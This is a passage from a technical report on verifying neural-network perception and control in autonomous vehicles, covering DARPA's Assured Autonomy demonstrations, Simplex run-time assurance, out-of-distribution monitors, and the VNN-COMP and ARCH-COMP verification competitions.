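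They also built a different kind of generator, whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of conditions, while a range of z₁ in a GAN has no clear meaning. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) more simply generates one image per state. This avoids the unrealistic variation a GAN can add but removes real variation in light and weather.

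Akinwande and colleagues' generator for color images of the road scored 0.82 on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the earlier GAN. It was also more faithful on the taxiing images, though they did not repeat the taxiing proof. With color images, they decided more than 80% of the braking cells, but only after replacing the original perception network with a simpler and less accurate one. They trained and tested the generator entirely on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

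### Error rates in place of the camera

Other researchers avoid modeling images altogether. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images from Boeing and counted its mistakes. For example, when the true heading error was in the category around zero, TaxiNet classified it correctly in 4,748 of 7,035 cases (67.5%). A table of such frequencies replaces both the camera and the network. A program called a probabilistic model checker then combines the table with a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, but the accuracy of the result is limited by the sample of images.

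In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of sample matters by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts out centered and straight, the worst-case probability of an error over 40 time steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. With all the images combined, it was 31%.

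Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for light that changes unpredictably. If every stretch of taxiing, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a condition where that limit still applies, then the probability of an error over k stretches in any order is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 5%, ten stretches already give a bound of 40%.

Both studies assume that the images are independent. This is doubtful when the afternoon shadow stays in view from one image to the next, because the network may then make the same mistake many times in a row. Independent mistakes would partly cancel out.

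*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) addresses this by allowing for any error up to a given size at every moment. It also shows that the effect of these errors depends on the controller. A controller that responds strongly to cross-track error overcorrects when the network misjudges the position, and can steer the aircraft off the runway. One that responds strongly to heading error can let the aircraft drift off course while the estimated heading looks correct.

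### Is a search in simulation formal verification?

Seshia and colleagues use the term "formal verification" for any verification technique that draws on formal methods, including simulations that check formal specifications and use heuristics to look for violations, though they note that some people call this "semi-formal". The taxiing study has much in common with a proof. Temporal logic defines precisely what counts as a failed run, and the Scenic program defines exactly which scenes are in scope. One run in which the simulated aircraft leaves the runway also disproves the claim that it never does, as conclusively as a counterexample from Marabou would.

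A search that finds no failures does not show that none exist. A set of 4,000 random runs would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects one scene in 10,000. Random runs do support statistical conclusions. For example, the 55.2% success rate is probably within 1.5 percentage points of the true rate for scenes from that Scenic program. But this rate measures how often TaxiNet fails, not whether it would fail in a particular untested scene. A search that targets failures does not support even this estimate, because it no longer draws scenes at their original frequencies.

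Păsăreanu and colleagues write that VerifAI can find counterexamples but cannot give guarantees. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Fremont and Seshia, likewise write in *ScenicProver* that this kind of search provides no probabilistic guarantees. If formal verification means a proof for every input in a stated set, the taxiing study is very good testing against a formal specification, not verification. DARPA was less careful in 2020, when it reported that the technologies tested with Boeing, including VerifAI, could "provably" improve safety, although Fremont and colleagues' study contains no such proof.

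The search was, however, more useful for finding out what was wrong with TaxiNet than a proof based on a narrow generator would have been. It sampled scenes sparsely, but across 2 kilometers of runway and 12 hours of daylight, and this range revealed the problems with the crossing and the shadow.

ScenicProver combines the two approaches. In its main example, a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within half a meter, the median is too, whatever the camera measures. Vin and colleagues can therefore prove that the distance is accurate in conditions where the manufacturers guarantee both sensors, and use simulations only for the other conditions. With the same amount of computation, this gave a stronger probabilistic guarantee than testing the whole system at once.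 The result still depends on the manufacturers' guarantees and on how well the Scenic program matches real traffic.

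## Demonstrations on vehicles, with run-time monitors

Fremont and colleagues' best version of TaxiNet still failed in 14% of simulated runs, and nobody had a proof that covered a full-sized camera network in a moving vehicle. Even so, the Assured Autonomy teams put learned components on an aircraft, an Army vehicle and an undersea vehicle during the program's first phase. For safety they relied mainly on run-time monitors and simple backup controllers, which can protect a vehicle even without any proof about the network.

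### A trusted controller in reserve

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, a form of what the Air Force calls run-time assurance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a framework in which control can pass from an unverified advanced controller to a backup that keeps the system safe. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, operates most of the time. The backup is usually more cautious but simple enough to analyze. Separate software selects which controller to use.

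In the braking controller with the KeYmaera X proof, the distance condition is the switching rule. It leaves the backup enough room to stop from any state the car could reach before the next check. The proof covers this condition, the backup and the model of the car, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

Run-time assurance predates the DARPA teams' work on it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), credit Sha and others with the original design. Cofer's slides for Collins Aerospace, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), cite a 2013 AFRL report on run-time assurance. Koutsoukos, who co-wrote that report, later helped lead Vanderbilt's Assured Autonomy project. Run-time assurance can also be used without machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*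 (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes over from a human pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The same paper calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until researchers can prove more about neural networks.

Later versions relax the original design. Phan and colleagues added rules for handing control back to the network and retrained it during operation. Mehmood and colleagues removed the need to verify the backup in advance. Before their software accepts a command, it checks that a planned sequence of backup commands would keep the system safe afterward. If the check fails, it carries out the last sequence that passed. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

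Cofer raised a more basic doubt, whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They can if the monitor only has to compare a speed with a limit. A monitor that has to notice obstacles needs some form of perception of its own, and researchers have since extended Simplex in that direction, for example in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), a design for air taxis. The monitors also need testing. Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's test office, made that point in the panel slides of Rogers, Zacharias and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Rely on That AI?*

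Karsai and colleagues tried a Simplex system on the small F1/10 racing car, with a large network that turned camera images into steering commands. Their software checks the latest command without analyzing the network. It assumes the command stays fixed for a short time and over-approximates the positions the car could reach under its equations of motion. If that set touches an obstacle, a slower controller takes over and steers toward open gaps. The check took about 7 to 20 milliseconds on average. The car was moving at 1 meter per second, so it traveled no more than about 2 centimeters in that time.

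This replaces a hard problem about a large image network with an easier one about a car with a few state variables. The slides show collisions without the check and none with it. The team measured computing time over 20 runs for each of two controllers, which is enough to estimate timing but not safety. Even if all 20 runs with one controller were collision-free, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate would be 14%.

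### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

The reachability check works only if the software knows where the obstacles are. When that information comes from a learned component, engineers also want a warning when the component's inputs no longer resemble its training data. Vanderbilt's monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training, it reconstructs unfamiliar images much less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is.

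To decide how much error is too much, the engineers set aside some familiar images for calibration. Karsai, in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, explains the rule, which comes from conformal prediction. For each new image, the monitor computes

p = share of calibration images with an error at least as large,

and raises an alarm if p is below a threshold ε.

Suppose 4 of 1,000 calibration images have a larger error than the new image. Then p = 0.004, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so the monitor raises an alarm. But by construction, about 1% of ordinary images also have a p-value below 0.01. Vanderbilt tested its monitor on a simulated car that processes 20 images a second. At that rate, the monitor would raise a false alarm every 5 seconds on average, or 720 an hour.

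Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms, but the number of calibration images limits how low it can usefully go. One false alarm an hour would require a threshold of 1 in 72,000, and the monitor would need roughly that many calibration images to identify anything so rare. The car's perception network had only 8,160 training images. Even if the engineers used all of them for calibration and set the monitor to respond only to an image stranger than all of them, it would raise a false alarm about every seven minutes. A lower threshold would also make the monitor miss more of the images that really are unfamiliar.

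A monitor can do better by combining several images. In one version of the method, each image multiplies a running score by 0.5/√p. An image with p = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, and one with p = 0.81 multiplies it by about 0.56. A single odd image therefore soon loses its effect, but five in a row with p = 0.01 multiply the score by 3,125. For familiar images the factor averages 1. If their p-values are independent, a score that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

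Images taken a twentieth of a second apart are not independent, however. If a puddle makes one image look odd, it probably affects the next ten too. Karsai and colleagues acknowledge that p-values from successive inputs may not be independent, and they tune the alarm threshold on data. Engineers therefore measure the false-alarm rate of such a monitor but have not proved it.

In the simulation, the training images showed at most light rain, and the monitor detected heavier rain. Karsai and colleagues describe the false alarms as few and the delay as short. The rain changed only the images and not the car's grip on the road, so the test isolated the effect of unfamiliar images fairly well.

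Karsai lists three possible causes of an alarm: a rare example of a familiar kind, something truly new, or training examples that were never independent. An alarm does not prove that the network has made a mistake, because the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly. It may also fail on a familiar image without setting off an alarm.

### Updating the safety case during a mission

An alarm has to change something. Neema's plan for Assured Autonomy was that it should change the assurance case, and Vanderbilt built a tool for this called *ReSonAte* (2021). The tool starts from a bow-tie diagram, which connects threats to a hazard and shows the barriers that are supposed to stop each threat. As *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains, engineers estimate how often each threat occurs and how often each barrier works under different conditions.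 The conditions include sensor failures and the output of the monitors. For one threat and one barrier, the calculation is

λ = frequency of the threat × (1 − probability that the barrier works),

probability of the hazard within time t = 1 − e^(−λt).

If an undersea vehicle meets three obstacles an hour and avoids 99.9% of them in normal conditions, its hazard rate λ is 0.003 an hour, and the probability of a collision in the next two hours is 0.6%. If it avoids only 95% when the sonar monitor is raising an alarm, the rate rises to 0.15 an hour and the two-hour probability to 26%, which is high enough to justify surfacing.

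This calculation is fast enough to run on the vehicle because the engineers prepared the table of probabilities in advance. They estimate these probabilities from calibration data, which is a weakness because an alarm for unfamiliar inputs goes off in the conditions for which they are likely to have the least data.

SGT, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on the same problem for taxiing aircraft. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) quantify how much confidence to place in a perception network. They intend the result for regulators approving the network and for software that switches to another configuration during operation. At NASA, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, proposed connecting the assurance case to the software operators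 use to supervise a remote vehicle. The practice has not become routine. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) still describes traditional methods as often separating development evidence from operational evidence.

### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

For the taxiing demonstration, Boeing provided a simulator and a small test aircraft, while Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT provided assurance software. Collins did not try to show that the camera network was reliable. Instead, Cofer's slides describe three monitors that estimate the distance from the centerline by other means:

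- One adds up velocities from GPS and is the preferred source.
- One looks for the painted line with conventional image processing, and its estimates can also correct the GPS position.
- One adds up measured accelerations and serves when the other two are unavailable.

The last of these is useful only briefly. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 meters per second squared produces a position error of half a meter after 10 seconds and one larger than Boeing's 1.5-meter limit after about 17 seconds.

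A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a "contingency manager" then tells the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated both the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. These proofs cover the logic around the network, but Cofer wrote that engineers could not yet rely on formal methods for the network itself.

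Collins Aerospace then tested the monitors with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One network was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The company likewise describes its Phase 1 demonstration as including a simulated defect in the learned component.

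Staging a fault lets researchers test a monitor without waiting for the network to fail, but it only measures how well the monitor handles that fault. The risk in service also depends on how often faults occur and whether the conditions that cause errors in the network also cause errors in the monitor. Low sun, for example, could affect both the network and the image-processing monitor.

DARPA reported that in the exercise with the real aircraft, the software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When the camera feed was noisy or blocked, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume. DARPA attributed these responses to an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects an anomalous input and selects a safe reaction. DARPA's account does not give the number of runs, missed obstacles or needless stops. The exercise shows that the network, the monitors and the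 aircraft's controls could work together in real time, which a proof on paper cannot show, but it provides almost no information about failures that happen once in a thousand runs.

### The Army's off-road vehicle

HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. HRL's *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018) set out a plan to prove safety from a physical model and then monitor the model's assumptions, such as road friction, while the vehicle runs.

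One learned component classified the vehicle's LiDAR points as ground or non-ground so that the vehicle could find obstacles. DARPA reported that this component satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" and performed significantly better than a baseline, but did not specify the properties or the size of the improvement.

More information about the steering is public. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, trained a network to reach a given point with a given heading. They described the vehicle's position by two points, the centers of its tightest left and right turns. If the turning radius is 5 meters, moving the vehicle 30 centimeters sideways shifts both points by 30 centimeters, and so does rotating it by about 3.4 degrees. A single distance therefore measures errors in both position and heading. The researchers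 used this distance as a penalty in training, and it also made the proof manageable. With ordinary coordinates, software had spent hours just trying to simplify the formulas.

A proof in KeYmaera X, which took several person-months, established that from every state in a defined safe region, a safe command exists until the vehicle reaches its target, and that safe commands keep the vehicle in the region. A tool called ModelPlex then turned the proof into a monitor, which checks a few inequalities before each command and substitutes a safe command if they fail.

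The proof assumes a vehicle that steers instantly on flat ground. In a simple simulator with similar assumptions, an early network reached more than 99% of randomly chosen feasible targets. The real MRZR responded more slowly and less accurately, so the team had to train a new network on a much more realistic simulation. Army evaluators liked the new network and reported that it followed the planned path more closely than the existing controller. They said the existing controller felt "robotic", while the network felt like a student driver and sometimes accelerated too hard. Kopylov and colleagues call these impressions anecdotal.

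The monitor worked in the simple simulator but was "not yet applicable to the real vehicle", because the vehicle behaved too differently from the model. Neither the proof nor the monitor therefore covered the network that drove well on real ground. DARPA's account mentions computer-checked proofs and a successful drive close together, so a reader could easily conclude that the proofs covered the drive.

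The road test also showed that one of the proof's assumptions did not always hold. The theorem assumes that the planner, a separate program, supplies only targets the vehicle can reach, but the MRZR's planner sometimes supplied others. The Army center is still working on planning. Two of its staff are listed on the Automotive Research Center's project *Verified Planning for Uncrewed Ground Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, which began at the end of 2025.

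### The undersea vehicle and the ALC toolchain

Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that had to inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map. In Vanderbilt's design, one learned component interpreted sonar images and another chose the speed and heading. A conventional controller then carried out those commands.

The Vanderbilt team proved that the network choosing speed and heading keeps the vehicle from hitting the obstacle for one step, starting from a given set of states. To extend this to a whole mission, the researchers would have to show that each step ends in a state from which the next one is also safe, as the induction does for the braking car. The proof also takes the sonar network's output as given, so a monitor had to check that output for problems, such as no longer detecting the pipe.

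A proof with several assumptions needs several monitors, and none of them is perfect. The Pennsylvania researchers studied how to combine them in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), using a simulator that Northrop Grumman helped develop. If two assumptions each hold with 95% probability, both hold with at least 90% probability, whether or not they are independent, but with ten such assumptions the guaranteed probability that all of them hold falls to 50%.

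Engineers organized this work with Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain, named after the university's project on Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-physical systems. They use it to draw the system's architecture, run simulations to collect data, train networks and their monitors, test them, and attach the test results to an assurance case. The toolchain also records the data, settings and earlier network used to train each network. Retraining makes old evidence obsolete, so engineers need these records to know which claims have lost their support.

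According to DARPA, the learned components significantly reduced the time and energy the test mission required, and combined into one mission what would normally take several. DARPA published no figures for these performance gains, or for collisions or alarms. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* sets "very low" missed alarms and "low" false alarms as criteria for success, without numbers. The project's own demonstrator was a small mobile robot that moves similarly to an undersea vehicle.

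### Later flights and use in service

In the second phase, Collins and Boeing moved on to avoiding other aircraft and later tested the system in flight. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a test aircraft and a second one playing the intruder. When an alert came in, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a new route. The assurance software predicted where each route would lead and where the intruder would go, then selected a plan. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and, again, a deliberately defective network. Cofer's slides give no count of encounters or interventions.

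This time the team also analyzed the network itself, using Marabou. The analysis showed that the network always turned away from the intruder, as it should, when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This is the clearest example in the demonstrations of verification and monitoring supporting each other, because the verifier found a specific defect in advance and the backup planner gave the aircraft another route if the defect occurred.

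There is little public evidence about the end of the program. The abstract of DARPA's *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox, workshops, a verification competition and a planned release through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It includes no accident rate or count of physical trials avoided, although Neema had hoped to reduce those trials by a factor of 1,000.

There is also no documented case of a fielded military system that uses Assured Autonomy's monitors. DARPA's RACER program gave off-road autonomy software to Army and Marine Corps units, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, and machine-learning agents flew the X-62A test jet in 2023 under Air Combat Evolution. Both programs were separate from Assured Autonomy, so they are not evidence that its tools reached service. AFRL has continued to work on run-time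 assurance. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), its researchers used drones to demonstrate learned controllers for inspecting spacecraft.

Civil aviation offers the best-documented path toward practical use. Collins worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on a 2023 report about formal methods for machine learning. According to Cofer, the report proposed formal methods as an anticipated way to meet some of the agency's certification objectives. Its practical example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. Cofer recommended starting with functions whose failure has minor consequences, or with small networks that read a few well-defined sensor values, "not images".

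## Competitions and their benchmarks

Competitions come closer to a controlled comparison of verification tools than the vehicle demonstrations do. The organizers give every tool the same problems and publish what each one solved. In the demonstrations, each team had its own vehicle, networks and requirements, so the results can't be used to rank the tools. The competition benchmarks also show which problems researchers thought worth working on in a given year.

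VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, tests networks in open loop. ARCH-COMP, part of a workshop on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, added a category for neural network controllers in closed loop in 2019.

### Formats, scores and penalties

A VNN-COMP benchmark is a set of related problems, called instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with or without a graphics processor.

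Since 2021, the competition has required two file formats. An ONNX file stores a network's layers and weights so that any tool can read them. A VNN-LIB file stores the specification by describing a counterexample. For local robustness, the counterexample is an image within ε of the photograph that gets a different label. If no such image exists, the property holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers and contrasts them with methods for training networks to have a property, which have no such formal language.

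The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not express properties that link a network's output to its input or compare two networks. People who proposed benchmarks worked around this by changing the network. In one benchmark, they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, where the specification could refer to them. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, removes these limits, and that every benchmark in the main part of that year's competition came in both the old and new formats.

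A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and running out of time costs nothing. If a tool is right with probability p, then answering gains it

10p − 150(1 − p)

points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 93.75%. The organizers raised the penalty to this level after 2022. In 2025, they stopped giving extra points for speed.

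The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, with a minimum of zero. All benchmarks therefore count equally, however many instances they have. One instance is worth about 8 points in cersyve, which has 12 instances, but less than 0.1 in safeNLP, which has 1,080.

ARCH-COMP is less formal and does not rank the tools. Participants choose the problems on an online forum. In 2019 each team ran its tool on its own computer, but now all the tools run on the same server. Closed loops still have no counterpart to VNN-LIB, and the organizers write specifications in a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues think a standard format might make it easier for new tools to enter.

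### Closed-loop tools in 2019 and 2026

The 2019 competition had three tools and five problems, which makes 15 combinations. There were results for only eight of them. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain most of the gaps:

- NNV had no result for three problems. One controller could only push with full force to the left or right, another system made NNV run out of memory, and a third needed two control inputs when NNV allowed one.
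- Sherlock solved four problems, including the three that its own developers had contributed.
- Verisig had results for two problems, both with networks that its team had retrained using smooth functions instead of ReLU.

In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. This benchmark was hard for all three tools because each step can branch into two, so the number of possible paths may double every time. Verisig took about 26 hours of computing to cover half a second of motion from part of the starting set.

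Only the cruise control benchmark had results from all three tools. Even that comparison was loose, because Verisig used a different network, and Sherlock and Verisig each reported times or results for only a small part of the starting range.

None of these tools entered in 2026, though two of the four entrants, CORA and CROWN-Reach, share software with them. The other two entrants were immrax and JuliaReach. There were 12 problems, among them cruise control and two more from 2019. The results for three of the 12 show how uneven the tools are:

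| | Cruise control | Quadrotor | Spacecraft docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.2 s | 33 s | undecided after 95 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 3,466 s | no result |
| JuliaReach | 0.5 s | smaller starting set only, 10 s | smaller starting set only, 7 s |
| immrax | 0.1 s, with continuous control | no result | no result |

In 2019, Sherlock needed just under 4 seconds for cruise control, but the range of positions for the front car was only a twentieth as wide. On a simple model of a car steering toward a target, Sherlock took 329 seconds, while three of the tools in 2026 took 7 to 11 seconds. Faster computers account for some of that difference. The times for a third problem, the cart steadied by a rotating weight, are not comparable because the organizers have doubled the size of the region the system must stay in.

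JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after its developers shrank the starting set to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions. Simulations suggest that the controller is correct for the full set, so the limitation lies in the tool's precision.

The docking problem has been open for longer than the 2026 edition. One spacecraft approaches another and must respect a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

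speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance,

in meters and seconds, for 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear rule, the only one of its kind in the competition. The starting conditions probably contribute too. The nearest starting point is 99 meters away, where the limit is 0.403 meters per second, and the fastest start from there is 0.396. A verifier that overestimates the speed by 2% can no longer prove the property even at the first moment. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, the fastest start fell to 0.198 and the proof succeeded.

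The problem comes from a 2022 paper by Umberto Ravaioli, Kerianne Hobbs and others, which collected reinforcement learning tasks for aerospace. The competition's controller uses their training procedure with small changes. Hobbs also co-wrote the paper on faster star sets with Bak and colleagues, whose team included an AFRL researcher. This suggests a link to Air Force research, but not to Assured Autonomy.

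Progress from one year to the next has been slow. The 2026 organizers reused all 12 problems from 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same ones as the year before. The main change was that JuliaReach got faster, for example cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

Changing how a network is trained can speed up verification more than improving the verifier. In one problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle using one of two controllers. The verifier CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained in the usual way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

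### VNN-COMP in 2026 and the case of Vibecheck

VNN-COMP has grown more than its closed-loop counterpart. In 2025, seven tools completed the competition on 25 benchmarks. In 2026, there were 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances. Twenty-four of the benchmarks were in the regular track, where each benchmark needs votes from at least half of the participants, and the other six were in an extended track.

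α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2344.0 points out of a possible 2400. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 2278.6 points and 3,108 instances, far ahead of the French tool PyRAT, which had 1813.6 points. The order of the top three was the same in the extended track.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI writes the code. α,β-CROWN, by contrast, builds on papers going back to 2018, and its 2026 team had nine members. Vibecheck did much better than the Stony Brook group's earlier tool, nnenum, which scored 489.3.

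This suggests that implementing known verification methods has become much easier. It is weaker evidence that inventing new ones has, because Vibecheck combines published techniques such as bound propagation, star sets and adjustable slopes with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". They also had two advantages that a newcomer to another field might lack. Bak had been building verifiers for years, and they could test their code on thousands of public instances.

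If two people can build a leading verifier in two months, the software a research program produces has less lasting value than it used to. The algorithms and test problems matter more, since Vibecheck depended on both.

Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the regular track. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150, one fewer than the winner. Kaulen proposed using such results to identify benchmarks that no longer distinguish between good tools.

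### What the benchmarks are about

The table groups all 30 benchmarks of 2026 by what their networks do.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Instances | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8 | 557 | ACAS Xu, cruise control, quadrotor stability, power grids |
| Perception | 15 | 1,325 | photographs, traffic signs, object detection |
| Computer systems | 2 | 344 | database indexes, malware |
| Language | 1 | 1,080 | safeNLP |
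| Tests of the verifiers | 4 | 312 | logic puzzles, hidden counterexamples |

Some placements are debatable. LinearizeNN combines an image generator with the small taxiing network by Katz, Corso and colleagues, but it counts as control because it outputs a steering command. A network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last counts as perception in the broad sense that it estimates a condition from sensor readings. A network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a given distance also counts as perception. The malware classifier has the architecture of an image network, but its application is computer security.

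Ladner and colleagues had no descriptions for seven of the benchmarks, so these are classified here by name and network type. The least certain classification is "smart turn multimodal", which counts as perception because "multimodal" suggests several kinds of sensor input. Even if that benchmark, the power grid, the aircraft part and the picture generator were left out of both categories, control and perception would account for 19 of the 30.

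Language tasks make up a larger share of instances than of benchmarks. The safeNLP benchmark supplies almost a third of all instances, but the scoring rules give it no more weight than any other benchmark.

The competition still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 instances, nine years after Reluplex. Katz and colleagues needed days for some of these properties. The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186. Two new benchmarks use the ACAS Xu networks to try out the kinds of property that VNN-LIB 2.0 allows, and a third uses rewritten versions of some of these networks that compute the same function but are harder to verify.

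### Wrong answers

A verifier is useful only if people can trust its proofs. In the 2026 regular track, the organizers recorded 955 wrong answers from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. Five other tools had between 1 and 14 wrong answers, including α,β-CROWN with 1. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

These figures combine two kinds of error. A tool may claim to have proved a false property, which is dangerous, or it may report a violation without a valid counterexample, which is mostly a nuisance. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blamed its penalties on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The safeNLP results fit this explanation, since 662 instances there have real counterexamples and Agate received 661 penalties. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error for NeuralSAT or nnenum.

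NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for answering 963 safeNLP instances correctly but lost 12,900 in penalties for 86 incorrect answers, so it scored zero on the benchmark. If it had left those 86 instances unanswered, it would have scored 89 out of 100 and narrowly passed PyRAT for third place.

The competition checks counterexamples by running them through the network, but it does not check proofs. It catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organizers know the answer in advance. Tools can therefore earn points by guessing. SobolBox, for example, evaluates a network at many well-spread points, then searches for extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report the property as proved. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counted 204 of them as correct and gave each the same 10 points as a real proof.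 SobolBox had only two wrong answers in total.

An unusual result on vision transformers shows how hard it is to judge a tool's reported proofs. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. On ordinary image classifiers from the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's method may suit transformers especially well. But the transformer benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

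Two other benchmarks test whether verifiers give wrong answers. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, using the idea behind the proof that verification is NP-complete. The correct answers are known, and half of the puzzles have a solution. SuperSimple received 14 penalties there, although it uses the same library of bound-propagation methods as α,β-CROWN. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, but their tool received its only penalty of the competition on it, which left Vibecheck in first place there.

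### Rounding and disputed answers

Rounding makes it hard even to decide whether a counterexample is valid. As Manino and colleagues explain, computers may get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. A verifier and the organizers' reference software can therefore compute different outputs for the same network and input.

Earlier competitions dealt with this by tolerating small violations of the specification, but that could lead them to accept counterexamples to true properties. For example, if a network returns its input x, it is true that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. But a judge who tolerates an input of 1.00005 would accept it as a counterexample, because the output is also 1.00005.

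Since 2026, the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points. Other tools that claim a proof receive no penalty in that case, so tools that disagree can both score.

This seems to have happened on the cruise control benchmark, which has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples for 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance had a proof from one tool and a counterexample from another. No tool received a penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule makes results reproducible but does not settle which answer is right in such borderline cases.

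In the long term, the organizers want tools to submit proofs that a separate program can check, which Marabou can already produce. This would expose guesses and false proofs. It would also make tools like Vibecheck easier to trust, because nobody would have to read their AI-written code to check their answers.

### Do benchmarks steer research?

There is good evidence that benchmarks can influence how verification tools develop. Manino and colleagues published a first set of neural network programs for testing software verifiers, and they report that most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024. The second, larger set had a more moderate effect. VNN-COMP has had similar effects on a smaller scale. PyRAT's developers extended their tool in 2026 to handle the multiple networks and more complex properties that VNN-LIB 2.0 allows, and NNV's developers choose a different strategy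 for each benchmark. VNN-COMP's organizers would like to reduce tuning to individual benchmarks, because it can raise scores without making a tool better at new problems.

But the benchmarks also reflect what the methods can already do. People who propose them often simplify a realistic network until verifiers have a chance:

- The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the proposers replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to verify.
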